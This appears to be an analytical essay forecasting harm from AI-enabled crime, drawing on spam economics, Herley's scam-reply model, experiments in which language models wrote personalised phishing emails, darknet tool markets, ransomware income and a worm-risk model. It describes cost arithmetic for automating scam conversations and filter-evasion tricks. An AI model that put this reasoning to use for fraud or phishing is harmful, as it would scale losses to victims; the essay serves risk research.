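To measure properly how much copying replaces buying, researchers need to know what the same people copied and bought, and they need something that changed how much those people copied for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Rob and Waldfogel could get such data only by surveying students. A field experiment would be better. *Friends or foes?* (Hardy, Krawczyk and Tyrowicz, 2015) pooled the existing studies in a meta-analysis, and the same researchers have run a field experiment on books. In one possible design, a publisher would remove pirate copies of a random half of its titles and compare their sales with the other half. Repeating this as copying grew would show whether lost sales had reached a ceiling, which would be the case if pirate copies rose tenfold and lost sales hardly changed.

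For AI-made sexual images, the number of victims is a better measure of harm than the number of images. Suppose researchers ask a new random sample of school pupils the same questions every year, and the number of images rises tenfold over two years. If the share of pupils who know of a fake image of themselves goes from 2% to 3%, offenders are mostly making more pictures of the same people, and harm is levelling off even though copying is not. If the share goes from 2% to 15%, easy copying is reaching new victims and piracy is a poor guide.

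Researchers could also compare countries that removed the image-making tools at different times. In music, lawsuits, site blocking and legal streaming overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate. Abusive images have no legal substitute, so if new victims became rarer soon after each removal, enforcement would be the likely cause.

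## Does cheaper contact with victims raise total harm? Evidence from spam

Piracy and spam both depend on copying that costs almost nothing, but spam is a closer match for AI-assisted fraud. A pirate site offers people something they want, while a spammer sends millions of messages that nearly everyone ignores and earns money only from the few who respond. Part of the worry about AI-assisted fraud is that cheaper contact will mean more victims. Researchers have measured what spammers earned and what spam cost everyone else, so we can check how much harm cheap contact did.

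### When spam pays

A spammer makes money when

messages × conversion rate × profit per sale > cost of sending + cost of handling replies

The conversion rate is the share of contacted people who end up paying. In a fraud, the "sale" is a successful theft.

Postal advertisers face the same condition with much higher costs. A million advertising letters cost at least $250,000 and bring in about 21,500 replies, according to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). At the time, a spammer could hire someone to send a million emails for under $80, so two orders would cover the bill if each earned him $49.

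To measure the conversion rate, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a large botnet that sent spam. They ran eight infected machines that Storm used to pass instructions to other infected computers, and rewrote the links in the spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. Their fake pharmacy recorded what visitors put in their baskets and showed an error page at the checkout. Another campaign told people to download software to view an electronic postcard. The researchers replaced Storm's malware with a program that only reported that someone had run it.

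| Stage | Pharmacy spam | Postcard spam |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Messages that mail servers accepted | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases, or people who ran the program | 28 | 316 |

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Online pharmacies paid spammers a commission of 40% to 50%, so the sender would have earned at most about $1,366. Sending the messages at $80 per million would have cost about $27,800, or about 20 times that commission.

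*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) later put the price of sending at $20 to $50 per million messages, a figure quoted in the press article *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million a Year*. At $20, a spammer needs one order for every 2.4 million messages to break even, but the Storm botnet got one for every 12.4 million.

Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues think its owners were sending it for their own profit, so their main cost was paying two or three good programmers. The team observed only about 1.5% of the botnet and scaled up to estimate that the pharmacy campaign brought in about $9,500 on each active day, or $3.5 million a year if it never paused. The pharmacies would have kept about half of that. An IBM security expert had estimated that Storm earned millions of dollars a day.

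These estimates rest on 28 orders, a number consistent with a true average anywhere from about 19 to 40, and the team warned other researchers not to apply its conversion rates to other campaigns. The rate can vary widely. About one postcard message in 265,000 led someone to run the program, 47 times the rate for pharmacy orders, probably because people are more willing to open a free postcard than to spend $98. Each real infection would have given Storm another computer to send spam from.

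### Who bears the cost

Rao and Reiley estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. That is roughly $100 of cost for every dollar of revenue, and the worldwide ratio must be higher, because the cost estimate covers only the United States.

*Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (Digitopoly, 2012) divides the harm from spam into the time people spend on messages that get past the filters and the spending on technology that stops the rest. Most of the harm therefore falls on people who never buy anything from spam.

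So cheaper sending can increase the number of messages much more than the number of buyers. Suppose three campaigns would each send a billion messages and earn $50 per order, and would bring in 2,000, 1,000 and 500 orders respectively. At $80 per million messages, each campaign costs $80,000 to send, and only the one with 2,000 orders makes a profit. At $20 per million, all three do. The number of messages triples, but orders rise only 75%, from 2,000 to 3,500, because the newly profitable campaigns get fewer orders per message.

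Repetition has a similar effect. Storm's 347.6 million pharmacy messages went to 213.8 million different addresses, which means many people received the advertisement more than once. Someone who ignored the first message was probably a poor prospect for the second.

Forecasters of AI misuse therefore have to specify which harm they are predicting. If AI makes mass messaging cheaper, the nuisance and the cost of filtering could grow several times faster than the money offenders take.

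### Two forecasts from the early 2000s

In 2003 the Radicati Group, a market research firm, projected that spam would cost companies $20.5 billion that year and $198 billion in 2007 if nothing were done. The projection implies growth of about 76% a year.

Rao and Reiley's estimate of almost $20 billion for the United States came out five years after the end date of Radicati's projection. The world economy was then about four and a half times the size of the American one, so scaling up the estimate gives a worldwide cost of roughly $90 billion, less than half of what Radicati had projected. The gap would be wider if both figures covered the same groups, because Radicati counted only companies and the later estimate includes consumers.

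Radicati's projection turned out to be far too high. If it is read as an estimate of what would happen if nobody reacted, it is almost impossible to check, because companies did react and a multi-billion-dollar industry grew up to block spam. Rao and Reiley say the cost would have been much higher without that spending, so Radicati may have been right about the direction. TERA Consultants' piracy forecast has the same problem, since it assumed no significant change in policy.

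Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, predicted the opposite. In January 2004 he told an audience at the World Economic Forum that spam would be solved within two years.

He was wrong about the amount of spam people would send. In 2008, two years after his deadline, estimates put it at more than 120 billion messages a day, and in 2012 it was still about 100 billion.

He was much nearer the truth about what reached people's inboxes. Kanich and colleagues had Storm's computers send the pharmacy spam to test accounts they had opened. Gmail let about seven messages in 100,000 into the inbox, Yahoo about two, and Hotmail none. These services handled about a sixth of the addresses on Storm's lists. But a commercial filter at the researchers' own university department let through 131 in 100,000, and many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective protection.

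Gates was also partly right, but the improvement came mostly from filters, while he had expected charging senders to help most in the long run. According to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a blog post by an editor of the journal that published the paper, Rao and Reiley doubted that charging would work. No system existed for attaching payments to emails, and if recipients collected the fee, criminals could hijack other people's accounts and use them to send thousands of paid messages to their own.

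Measured by cost, spam was still an unsolved problem in 2012. The same history therefore supports three verdicts on Gates's prediction, and a forecaster who uses spam as a precedent for AI misuse can reach an alarming or a reassuring conclusion depending on the measure.

### Why better filters can mean more spam

Spam volume is an especially poor measure of harm because it can rise when defences improve. Suppose a filter that used to let through one message in 100 now lets through one in 1,000. A spammer who wants the same number of sales must send ten times as many messages. Someone counting sent messages would think the problem was getting worse, even though the same number reached people's inboxes. Kanich and colleagues write that filtering did lead spammers to send more.

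Filters also raise the spammer's costs. Mail providers share blacklists of computers that send spam, and 81% of the Storm computers that reported back to their operators appeared on one such list. Of those added after they began spamming, half were listed within an hour and a half. A spammer therefore needs a steady supply of newly infected machines.

Spammers found cheap ways around many obstacles. Conversable Economist describes several from Rao and Reiley's paper. When providers let users mark messages as spam, spammers used software to cast "not spam" votes for their own messages. In four months of Yahoo data from 2009, 63% of all "not spam" votes came from users who had never marked anything as spam. When websites began asking visitors to read distorted text to prove they were human, spammers hired people in low-wage countries to do it. The going rate fell from nearly $10 per thousand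 puzzles in 2007 to $1 in 2009.

Spammers' tricks did not fully offset the effect of filters. The best ones cost money for each message or account, and with so few buyers per million messages, even small costs matter. Rao and Reiley wanted to raise these costs further by pressuring the few banks that processed payments from spammers' customers.

### Why scammers write unconvincing emails

Each reply to the pharmacy campaign cost the spammers almost nothing because a website took the orders. Many frauds need a person to answer each reply, and this changes which message earns the most.

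*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune to anyone who first pays some fees. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. "Nigerian scam" was already a famous phrase, so a sender who wanted as many replies as possible would have named almost anywhere else.

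Herley argues that although sending the email is nearly free, the scammer does not want as many replies as possible, because each one starts a long exchange that may end with the person realising it is a scam. An absurd email puts off people who would have backed out later, so those who do reply are unusually gullible.

He expresses the problem as a threshold. If *G* is the net gain from a person who pays, *C* is the cost of dealing with a person who doesn't, and *d* is the share of people who would pay, then approaching everyone is profitable only when

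*d* > *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people would pay, the sender profits only if the gain from each of them is more than 99 times the cost of each failure. In ordinary spam, each failure costs close to nothing, so almost any share of buyers is enough.

A worse email can earn a scammer more. In a made-up example, a scammer sends a million emails and gains $2,000 from each person who pays.

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
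|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who pay | 12 | 8 |
| Profit if each failed conversation costs $20 | $4,240 | $14,160 |
| Profit if each failed conversation costs 20 cents | $23,802 | $15,982 |

At $20 per conversation, the scammer makes more profit with the absurd email even though it catches fewer victims, because he wastes $19,760 of effort on the 988 people who reply to the plausible email and don't pay.

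The explanation is persuasive, but Herley had little direct evidence for it. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that he counted the emails scammers sent without knowing which ones worked. Perhaps inexperienced scammers with little money copy a familiar story and mostly fail, while a smaller number of better emails bring in most of the profit. The threshold would still apply, but the wording of the emails would be weaker evidence of how scammers respond to it.

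### What changes when conversation is cheap

An AI model that can handle the exchange reduces *C*, the cost of a failed conversation. In the example, a fall from $20 to 20 cents makes the plausible email the better choice and raises the number of victims per million emails from eight to 12. The plausible email becomes the better choice once *C* falls to about $9.

The effect can be much larger when victims are rare. Suppose that 2,000 people in a population of 200 million would fall for a scam, and that a scammer shown one of them and one other person would pick out the potential victim 95% of the time. If the gain from each victim is 100 times the cost of an attempt, the scammer's most profitable plan in Herley's model is to approach only about 3,600 people, of whom about 70 pay. The other 1,930 or so potential victims escape because finding them would cost too much.

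If the cost of an attempt falls by 99% and nothing else changes, it becomes profitable to approach about 3.1 million people, of whom about 1,140 pay. Total harm rises sixteenfold, even though the scam is no more convincing, because the scammer can now make money despite contacting millions of people who don't pay.

The best reason to doubt that spam's history will repeat itself is the difference between the cost of sending messages and the cost of talking with victims. Sending was already cheap in 2003, so making it cheaper would change little. Conversation was expensive, which protected many people who would have paid if a spammer had talked to them. Carlini and colleagues made a similar argument about attackers who had to choose between targeting a few victims in depth and many victims superficially.

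The model leaves out two things that would reduce the increase. Rival scammers would compete for the same 2,000 people, and laundering the takings may still need human helpers. In this example, however far costs fall, there can be no more than 2,000 victims unless AI also makes the scam more convincing.

Herley also suggested wasting scammers' time with fake victims as a defence. Decoys work because scammers spend effort on each one, so their effect shrinks as conversation gets cheaper. At 20 cents a conversation, a defender would need 100 times as many decoys to impose the same cost. Defenders can also use AI to run decoys, and might be able to supply that many.

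### How much spam AI now writes

By April 2025 AI was writing 51% of spam, according to a study of malicious emails that an email security company had blocked (Wang 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). The share was 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment (TechRepublic, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*).

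Nobody can be sure whether a person or a machine wrote a particular email, so the study checked how often its detection software was wrong on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people almost certainly wrote. It found signs that attackers were using AI mainly to improve their English and to produce many versions of the same message.

Using AI to write spam does little to change whether it is profitable, because a spammer who sends the same text to ten million people already spends almost nothing per message on writing. Varied wording might get more messages past filters that look for repeated text, but the share of spam written by AI doesn't measure how many got past.

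Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, told TechRepublic that nobody should be concerned about AI-written spam for now, as long as it remained text. He was more worried about cheap voice cloning, which he expected to make impersonation much more effective.

The lower share in business email compromise is worth watching because these frauds often depend on conversation. In 2025, conversational attacks, which ask for a reply or a routine action instead of a click, made up 18% of the malicious emails that security staff identified, according to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026). One year's share can't show whether these attacks were becoming more common.

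### Whether AI emails work better

Two experiments measured how many people click on links in phishing emails. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested about 7,700 staff at a university that was running security training. Open-weight models searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what they found and wrote a tailored message. *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on 101 volunteers, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

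| Type of email | Clicked: university staff | Clicked: volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 4.1% | 12% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% | Not tested |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% | 54% |
| Personalised by AI, then checked by a person | Not tested | 56% |
| Personalised by people | 24.2% | 54% |

In the larger experiment, AI did no better than people at writing a generic email, but personalisation raised the click rate to about two and a half times that of a generic email. This fits Cidon's view that AI-written bulk spam is not much of a concern.

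The volunteers' rates are much higher partly because of the experiment's design. They had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails for a $5 gift card, and had told the researchers their field and where they studied or worked. Each group had only about 25 people. The university staff had received a warning a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, so they may have been more careful than usual. Their figure is the better guide to an ordinary workplace, but it came from small models that now lag well behind the best available. A current model would probably exceed 10%.

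AI personalisation is cheap compared with human labour. Heiding and colleagues spent about 34 minutes researching and writing each email by hand, while the AI version cost about four cents. Czybik and colleagues needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails by hand, which drew 24 clicks, or about half an hour per click. Their AI emails cost about three cents each, or about 30 cents per click.

At three cents, a personalised email costs 600 to 1,500 times as much to send as an ordinary spam message. The Storm botnet, however, sent about 33,000 messages for each visit to its pharmacy site, which at $20 to $50 per million comes to between 66 cents and $1.65 per visit. Personalised email is cheaper per visit, at 30 cents a click, but only if it reaches the inbox.

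The university had told its filter to accept the experimental emails, so the click rates leave out most of the difficulty of getting past filters, which made spam so unprofitable. The researchers tested the emails against the university's spam filter and other security software, which flagged one out of 3,949. But Czybik and colleagues say that repeated sender names would have exposed their campaign, and a criminal who sends thousands of emails from a new address may soon get it blacklisted.

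### What a click is worth

Heiding and colleagues also estimated that a personalised email brings in about $1.70 on average whether a human expert or an AI writes it, since both got the same click rate. But the expert sends two emails an hour, while the AI system sends 60 for each hour of its operator's time. After deducting the world's average wage, they estimate an hourly profit of about $1.20 for the expert and $98 for the AI.

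The click rates in this calculation were measured, but most of the other inputs are assumptions. The researchers assumed that 2.35% of clicks would lead to a payoff, the typical rate for legitimate online marketing, and that each payoff would be $136, an industry estimate. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimate too high.

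The calculation omits the cost of handling replies. If each click needed ten minutes of a person's time, the AI operator's 60 emails would create more than five hours of further work, and the $98 an hour would fall to about $13. If another AI did that work for a few cents, most of the $98 would remain. The gain therefore depends more on automating what happens after the click than on automating the writing of the email.

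Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the system also takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, which costs about $16,000. An attacker with the typical conversion rate would have to reach nearly 10,000 people to break even. That is easy for an established gang but harder for someone trying fraud for the first time. AI coding tools have probably cut the cost since that estimate.

Neither experiment measured money lost, and neither can show whether total harm has risen.

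### Whether AI filters can keep up

The same models can also detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious 381 emails were. It caught about 97% of the malicious ones and flagged none of the legitimate ones. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, and a filter that blocked even 1% of real mail would be unusable for most companies.

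Screening 1,000 emails with a model cost $3 to $9, or less than a cent each, while an attacker spends three or four cents on each tailored message. But screening a million bulk spam messages costs at least $3,000, and sending them costs only $20 to $50. At those prices, screening 100 billion spam messages a day would cost at least $300 million a day, more than spammers took in over a whole year. Mail providers would have to keep using cheap filters for most spam and save the expensive models for messages that look legitimate, including a good deal of honest mail.

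### A way to test Herley's argument

Researchers don't need to wait for loss figures to check whether automated conversation is changing fraud. If Herley is right that scammers use absurd stories to save effort, those stories should become rarer as AI takes over the replies. Researchers could randomly sample archived scam emails from each year since 2020 and ask readers who don't know the year how believable each story is.

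A shift in these scam emails from unlikely fortunes to stories an ordinary person might believe, such as an unpaid invoice or a message from a landlord, would suggest that talking to sceptics had become worth the effort for scammers, and that people whom this effort used to protect were at greater risk. If four out of five such emails still mention a West African fortune in 2029, either AI has not made these conversations easy or Herley's explanation was wrong. Better grammar would be a misleading sign, because AI can polish a message without changing how much work the scam takes.

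## Do easier tools bring in many more offenders? Evidence from malware

AI lets each scammer reach more victims, but it could also raise total harm by turning more people into offenders. Murray and colleagues' human and simulated experts disagreed sharply about how many it would bring in. Malware offers some evidence, because criminals have been selling ready-made hacking tools to less skilled people since the early 2000s. Researchers call this commoditisation, the sale of criminal skills and tools as standard products that buyers can use without expertise. An AI model that writes malware on request is arguably another such product.

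### From lone authors to rented services

In 2000, the ILOVEYOU email worm infected about 50 million computers. One person had written it in roughly two weeks. GovAI's report on AI-enabled worms lists 13 major worms between 1999 and 2004 and attributes eight of them, some tentatively, to people working alone. Several of the worms' creators seem to have wanted to show off or cause chaos, and few had an obvious way to make money.

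Writing a successful worm then became much harder. Microsoft began releasing security updates on a regular schedule in 2003, and in 2004 a change to Windows XP's default settings raised the share of users with up-to-date systems from 5% to 90%. Email filters improved too. A study cited by GovAI found that the average piece of malware took about one month of one person's work in 2000 and about ten months by 2018.

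Cybercriminals specialised, so a newcomer no longer had to master every step of a crime. *Plug and Prey?* (Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) points to three early trades that researchers had already documented. "Pay-per-install" suppliers charged a fee to put a customer's malware on other people's computers. Developers of exploit kits sold software that infected people's computers through flaws in their web browsers. Booters rented out attacks that flood a target with traffic. Many observers expected this specialisation to make cybercrime grow rapidly.

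### What criminals sold on anonymous markets

Van Wegberg and colleagues tested that expectation with data from eight darknet markets between 2011 and 2017, including the original Silk Road and AlphaBay. They excluded drug listings and analysed about 44,000 others, which had more than 564,000 sales in total.

They defined a commodity as something interchangeable, so that a buyer can easily switch sellers. Economic theory suggests that people will buy commodities from strangers, but make more specialised things themselves or get them from someone they trust. Criminal commodities should therefore appear on anonymous markets with customer reviews.

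The team then worked out what criminals need by dividing eight kinds of crime, including ransomware, card theft and fake technical support, into 13 shared components. These included malware, email address lists and ways of turning stolen data into money (cash-out). Software trained on a hand-labelled sample sorted the listings into these components.

They found ten of the 13 for sale. The three they did not find were two specialised types of code and customer service for dealing with victims. These crimes involve a lot of routine labour of this kind.

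| Component | Listings | Minimum revenue, 2011 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-out, mostly stolen card details | 12,125 | $7,864,000 |
| Websites, hacked servers and anonymous connections | 664 | $286,000 |
| Spam services and address lists | 550 | $97,000 |
| Phone numbers, hacked phone accounts and ways past phone security | 261 | $75,000 |
| Malware, botnets and the other four components | 819 | $152,000 |

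Cash-out made up 93% of the revenue. Everything else on the list brought in about $610,000 in total over the whole period, less than a quarter of the $2.6 million that people spent on guides to scams and other ways of making money. Many people apparently wanted to learn how to commit these crimes, but few bought the tools.

Monthly revenue from everything except cash-out rose from about $5,000 in 2013 to $15,000 in 2017. The paper describes the overall pattern as rapid growth in one place but concludes that there was no evidence of rapid growth. Both descriptions are defensible, since sales tripled but remained tiny. The conclusion matters more for forecasting total harm.

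The revenue figures are minimums because the team counted customer reviews, and not every buyer leaves one. They estimated sales of $223 million for all of AlphaBay, including drugs, while American prosecutors put deposits at $450 million. Even if the true revenue from tools were twice the estimate, the market for them would still be very small.

A more serious weakness is that the markets did not cover every kind of sale. Van Wegberg and colleagues acknowledge that subscriptions, non-English offers and schemes in which partners share the proceeds are poorly suited to such sites. Their study therefore shows that one-off sales of criminal tools to strangers did not take off, but it cannot show that renting or sharing tools had little effect.

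### What let ransomware grow

Ransomware was the most prominent kind of malware on these markets, yet the whole malware category earned only about $58,000 in six years. Van Wegberg and colleagues contrast this with an FBI estimate that ransomware made over $1 billion in 2016. That estimate is probably too high. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, gives a total of about $2.4 billion in reported ransomware payments for 2013 to 2021 in *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), though another passage of the report gives only $1.56 billion. The report lists another $2.1 billion for the next three years, so reported payments did grow.

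Ransomware avoids several problems that had held back other crimes. Someone who steals card details has to use them before the bank cancels the card, which may be why cash-out dominated the anonymous markets. A ransomware gang instead has the victim buy cryptocurrency and send it. Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the payments reported to FinCEN. The gang still has to launder the money, but it can collect a large sum from a stranger abroad without going through a bank.

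Affiliate schemes also gave malware developers a stake in their users' crimes. The developers of a ransomware program let other criminals, called affiliates, use it in return for a share of each ransom. On the anonymous markets, by contrast, the typical malware listing earned its seller about $23, however much the buyer went on to steal. Sharing the ransom gives developers a reason to keep the software working and to help with negotiations, and affiliates need little money up front.

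Affiliates can also buy access to a victim's network from specialists called initial access brokers. Payments to these brokers rose from around $1 million in 2020 to $14 million, according to SANS, a security training organisation. That $14 million, paid in a single year, is more than the total Van Wegberg and colleagues recorded for criminal components over six years.

Data theft helped keep ransomware profitable as defences improved. A company with good backups can restore its files without paying, so around 2019 gangs began copying files before encrypting them, then threatening to publish the copies. Some now skip the encryption. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes gangs that use no sophisticated hacking. They study law firms' websites, then telephone senior partners and trick them into giving up data. Coveware helps companies respond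 to extortion, so it has an interest in alarming them, but the method fits the wider pattern of criminals preferring simple techniques that work.

Nobody has measured how much each of these changes contributed. They happened one after another and reinforced each other. Most came from new ways of organising and collecting payment, and easier software alone had not been enough.

### More attacks, less income

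Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, publishes the most widely used figures for ransomware income. It revises its totals upward over time as it links more payments to gangs.

| Year | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $457 million | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | About $1.23 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | Probably $900 million or more |

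Ransomware payments were about $983 million in 2021, according to figures in IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*. They fell in 2022, but the drop was temporary, and a forecaster who took it as a sign of saturation would have been wrong within a year.

The decline since 2023 looks more durable, and it happened while attacks increased. Chainalysis (2026), in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, reports that the number of victims claimed by gangs rose 50% in 2025 while income fell 8%. About 28% of victims paid, compared with 63.8% in 2024, a figure given in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. These numbers imply a change in the average payment:

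income = number of victims × share who pay × average payment

0.92 = 1.5 × (28 ÷ 63.8) × 1.4

Gangs claimed 50% more victims, but the number who paid fell by about a third, and the average payment rose by about 40%. The founder of eCrime.ch, which counts these claims, told Chainalysis that attackers were "working harder for diminishing returns".

The 28% figure is uncertain. Gangs list victims on their websites to pressure them, so the lists may leave out companies that paid quickly. Some gangs also reposted old victims or copied names from rivals in 2025, which inflated the number of attacks and lowered the apparent share who paid. The security company Sophos found in its 2026 survey that 48% of organisations whose data had been encrypted paid, close to the average of the previous four years. Another company, Proofpoint, put the worldwide share at 54%, according to SC Media's *Ransomware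 payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). The surveys suggest that willingness to pay has fallen less than Chainalysis's figures imply, or hardly at all.

FinCEN's data, which don't depend on gangs' own claims, still show income falling much faster than attacks. Reported incidents fell only 2% between 2023 and 2024, from 1,512 to 1,476, but payments fell by a third, from $1.1 billion to $734 million. FinCEN notes that police had disrupted two of the largest gangs, ALPHV and LockBit, in the winter of 2023–24. Ten of the 267 strains that FinCEN identified accounted for about $1.5 billion of the $2.1 billion paid over three years, so the loss of a few large gangs can cut income sharply even if smaller groups keep attacking.

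The market for access to victims' networks also looks saturated. The average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures a security firm gave Chainalysis. The firm attributes the drop to an oversupply of cheap access, caused partly by automation and AI tools. Some analysts now count as many as 85 active extortion groups. In the first half of 2026, gangs claimed 4,641 attacks, only 6% more than a year earlier, according to inside-it.ch's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026).

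So easier entry probably brought in more offenders, who competed for roughly the same amount of money. This supports the prediction that average takings fall as more offenders enter a criminal market.

However, victims can suffer heavy losses without paying a ransom. The casino company MGM refused to pay in 2023 and put its losses at over $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. In 2025 a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover halted production in several countries and did an estimated $2.5 billion of damage, about three times the total ransoms Chainalysis traced that year. If AI brings in thousands of incompetent extortionists who rarely get paid, ransom income may stay flat while costs to hospitals and factories rise.

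### Two worms and a short record

The Jaguar Land Rover attack illustrates heavy-tailed losses, in which a few cases account for most of the harm. Florêncio and Herley found the same pattern in crime surveys, where one or two answers can determine the total. The harm from worms is even more concentrated in a few cases.

In May 2017 WannaCry, a worm that the United States and others attribute to North Korea, encrypted files on about 230,000 computers within hours. It soon stopped spreading, but only because a security researcher found and triggered an off switch in its code. The following month Russia released NotPetya to damage Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world. Both relied on hacking tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had stolen from the US National Security Agency and published that April.

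GovAI estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The NotPetya figure comes mainly from a study that added $1.8 billion in losses at eight large companies outside Ukraine to a $7.3 billion fall in revenue among the businesses that depended on them. The WannaCry figure is a much rougher extrapolation from the costs to English hospitals. The WannaCry attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransoms.

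Records of such events tend to mislead when they are short. Suppose that a worm causing $100 billion of damage strikes on average once every 20 years, and that worms do $1 billion of damage in every other year. The true average is

0.05 × $100 billion + 0.95 × $1 billion = $5.95 billion a year

A forecaster with ten years of data has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no disaster, and would then estimate $1 billion a year, about a sixth of the true figure. If the ten years included one disaster, the estimate would be $10.9 billion, almost twice the true figure. The errors balance out over many such records, but a forecaster has only one, and the estimate from it is more likely to be too low than too high.

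The real record has this problem. GovAI counts two data-destroying worms that caused at least $1 billion of damage since 2009, a rate of about 13% a year. Their combined damage of $11 billion, spread over 16 years, averages roughly $0.7 billion a year. The same calculation at the end of 2016 would have given zero. GovAI also thinks that a worst-case version of either worm could have caused around $100 billion of damage. If WannaCry had done so, which its off switch may have prevented, the average would be about $7 billion a year, ten times as high.

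Even the 13% rate is very uncertain, because two events in 16 years are consistent with anything from one every 66 years to nearly one every two years. That range also assumes that the attacks were independent, but both depended on the same leak, so a forecaster could reasonably treat them as a single event.

### GovAI's estimate of what AI could add

GovAI avoids relying on the raw frequency by splitting the risk into parts. For each of five types of attacker, it estimates the chance that they could launch a data-destroying worm in a given year and the chance that at least one of them would want to. Multiplying the two gives the chance of an attack by that type, *p*ᵢ. The expected damage from the first major worm of the year is then

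(1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₅)) × damage per attack

| Type of attacker | Rough number | Able to do it now | At least one willing, if able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 1 million | About 0% | 99% |
| Lone professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | About 0% | 85% |
| Experienced teams, such as criminal gangs | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1% to 5% | 4% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 | 5% to 60% | 4% |
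| Leading states | About 5 | 90% to 100% | 3% |

The most capable attackers are the least willing to use worms. States worry about retaliation and about a worm reaching their allies, while gangs want to make money without attracting too much police attention. The gang behind Conficker, which infected about 10 million computers in 2008, hardly used it because it had become too notorious. Hobbyists and lone professionals are so numerous that at least one would almost certainly try, as the worms of 1999 to 2004 suggest.

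GovAI then asks what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of lone professionals to complete the hardest step, finding and exploiting the right kind of software flaw, within three months. It assumes that anyone can download the AI model and that the model has no safeguards, and it leaves out any benefit to defenders.

With rough middle values from the table, the chance of being able to attack is 2% for gangs, 30% for the smaller states and 95% for the leading ones, and the formula gives about a 4% chance of an attack each year. If AI raised lone professionals' chance of being able from zero to 10%, then with 85% willingness this group would add an 8.5% chance of an attack, bringing the total to about 12%. At $40 billion per attack, which is within GovAI's range of $10 billion to $150 billion, expected damage would rise from $1.6 billion to $4.9 billion a year.

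GovAI calculates that the increase is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Its survey had 21 respondents in the first round and 17 in the second. For 2026, the median expert thought this AI capability would multiply the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage by about 3.5, to 41%. The median forecaster expected the chance to triple, to 15%. Respondents' estimates of the total damage from such worms were much higher than the historical average even without the new capability, and GovAI considers them implausible.

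The respondents disagreed most about who would want to launch a worm. GovAI put the chance that at least one gang would be willing at 4%, the median expert at 60% and the median forecaster at 90%. Gangs' willingness may matter more than any estimate of what AI can do, because gangs have the skills to complete the remaining steps and could benefit from AI first.

The formula also treats everyone of the same type as equally capable. With tens of thousands of lone professionals, a quarter of whom could find the flaw, a few would probably be good enough to do the rest. GovAI acknowledges that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better. Adding one would probably raise the estimate.

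The Shadow Brokers leak is the closest thing to a test. It made powerful tools available to anyone, including about a million hobbyists, yet no lone hacker launched a major worm with them. This suggests either that the steps between having the tools and launching a worm are harder than they look, or that fewer people want to cause such damage than you would expect from the early worms. The test was short, though, because most people would have installed the relevant updates within about three months.

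AI is also better at this work than the survey's respondents expected, as they thought the capability would arrive around 2030 or soon after. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had written working attacks on a set of browser flaws 181 times, while an earlier model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. GovAI says it is hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version of such a model would meet its threshold.

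AI can also find flaws for defenders to fix, but people take time to install updates. GovAI therefore expects the danger to be greatest in the first few weeks or months after a more capable AI model comes out, and is unsure about the longer term. The worms of the early 2000s prompted Microsoft to improve its security, and another disaster might prompt similar improvements. The risk model counts only the first major worm, so it leaves out any security improvements or copycat attacks that follow.

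### Counting newcomers

The number of attacks is a poor measure of how many people have taken up crime, because one affiliate can attack hundreds of companies under several gangs' names. Each year, companies that trace cryptocurrency could instead count the wallets that received a share of a ransom for the first time, and follow their earnings for the next 12 months. Because one person may use many wallets, police who seize a gang's servers could check those counts against its list of affiliates.

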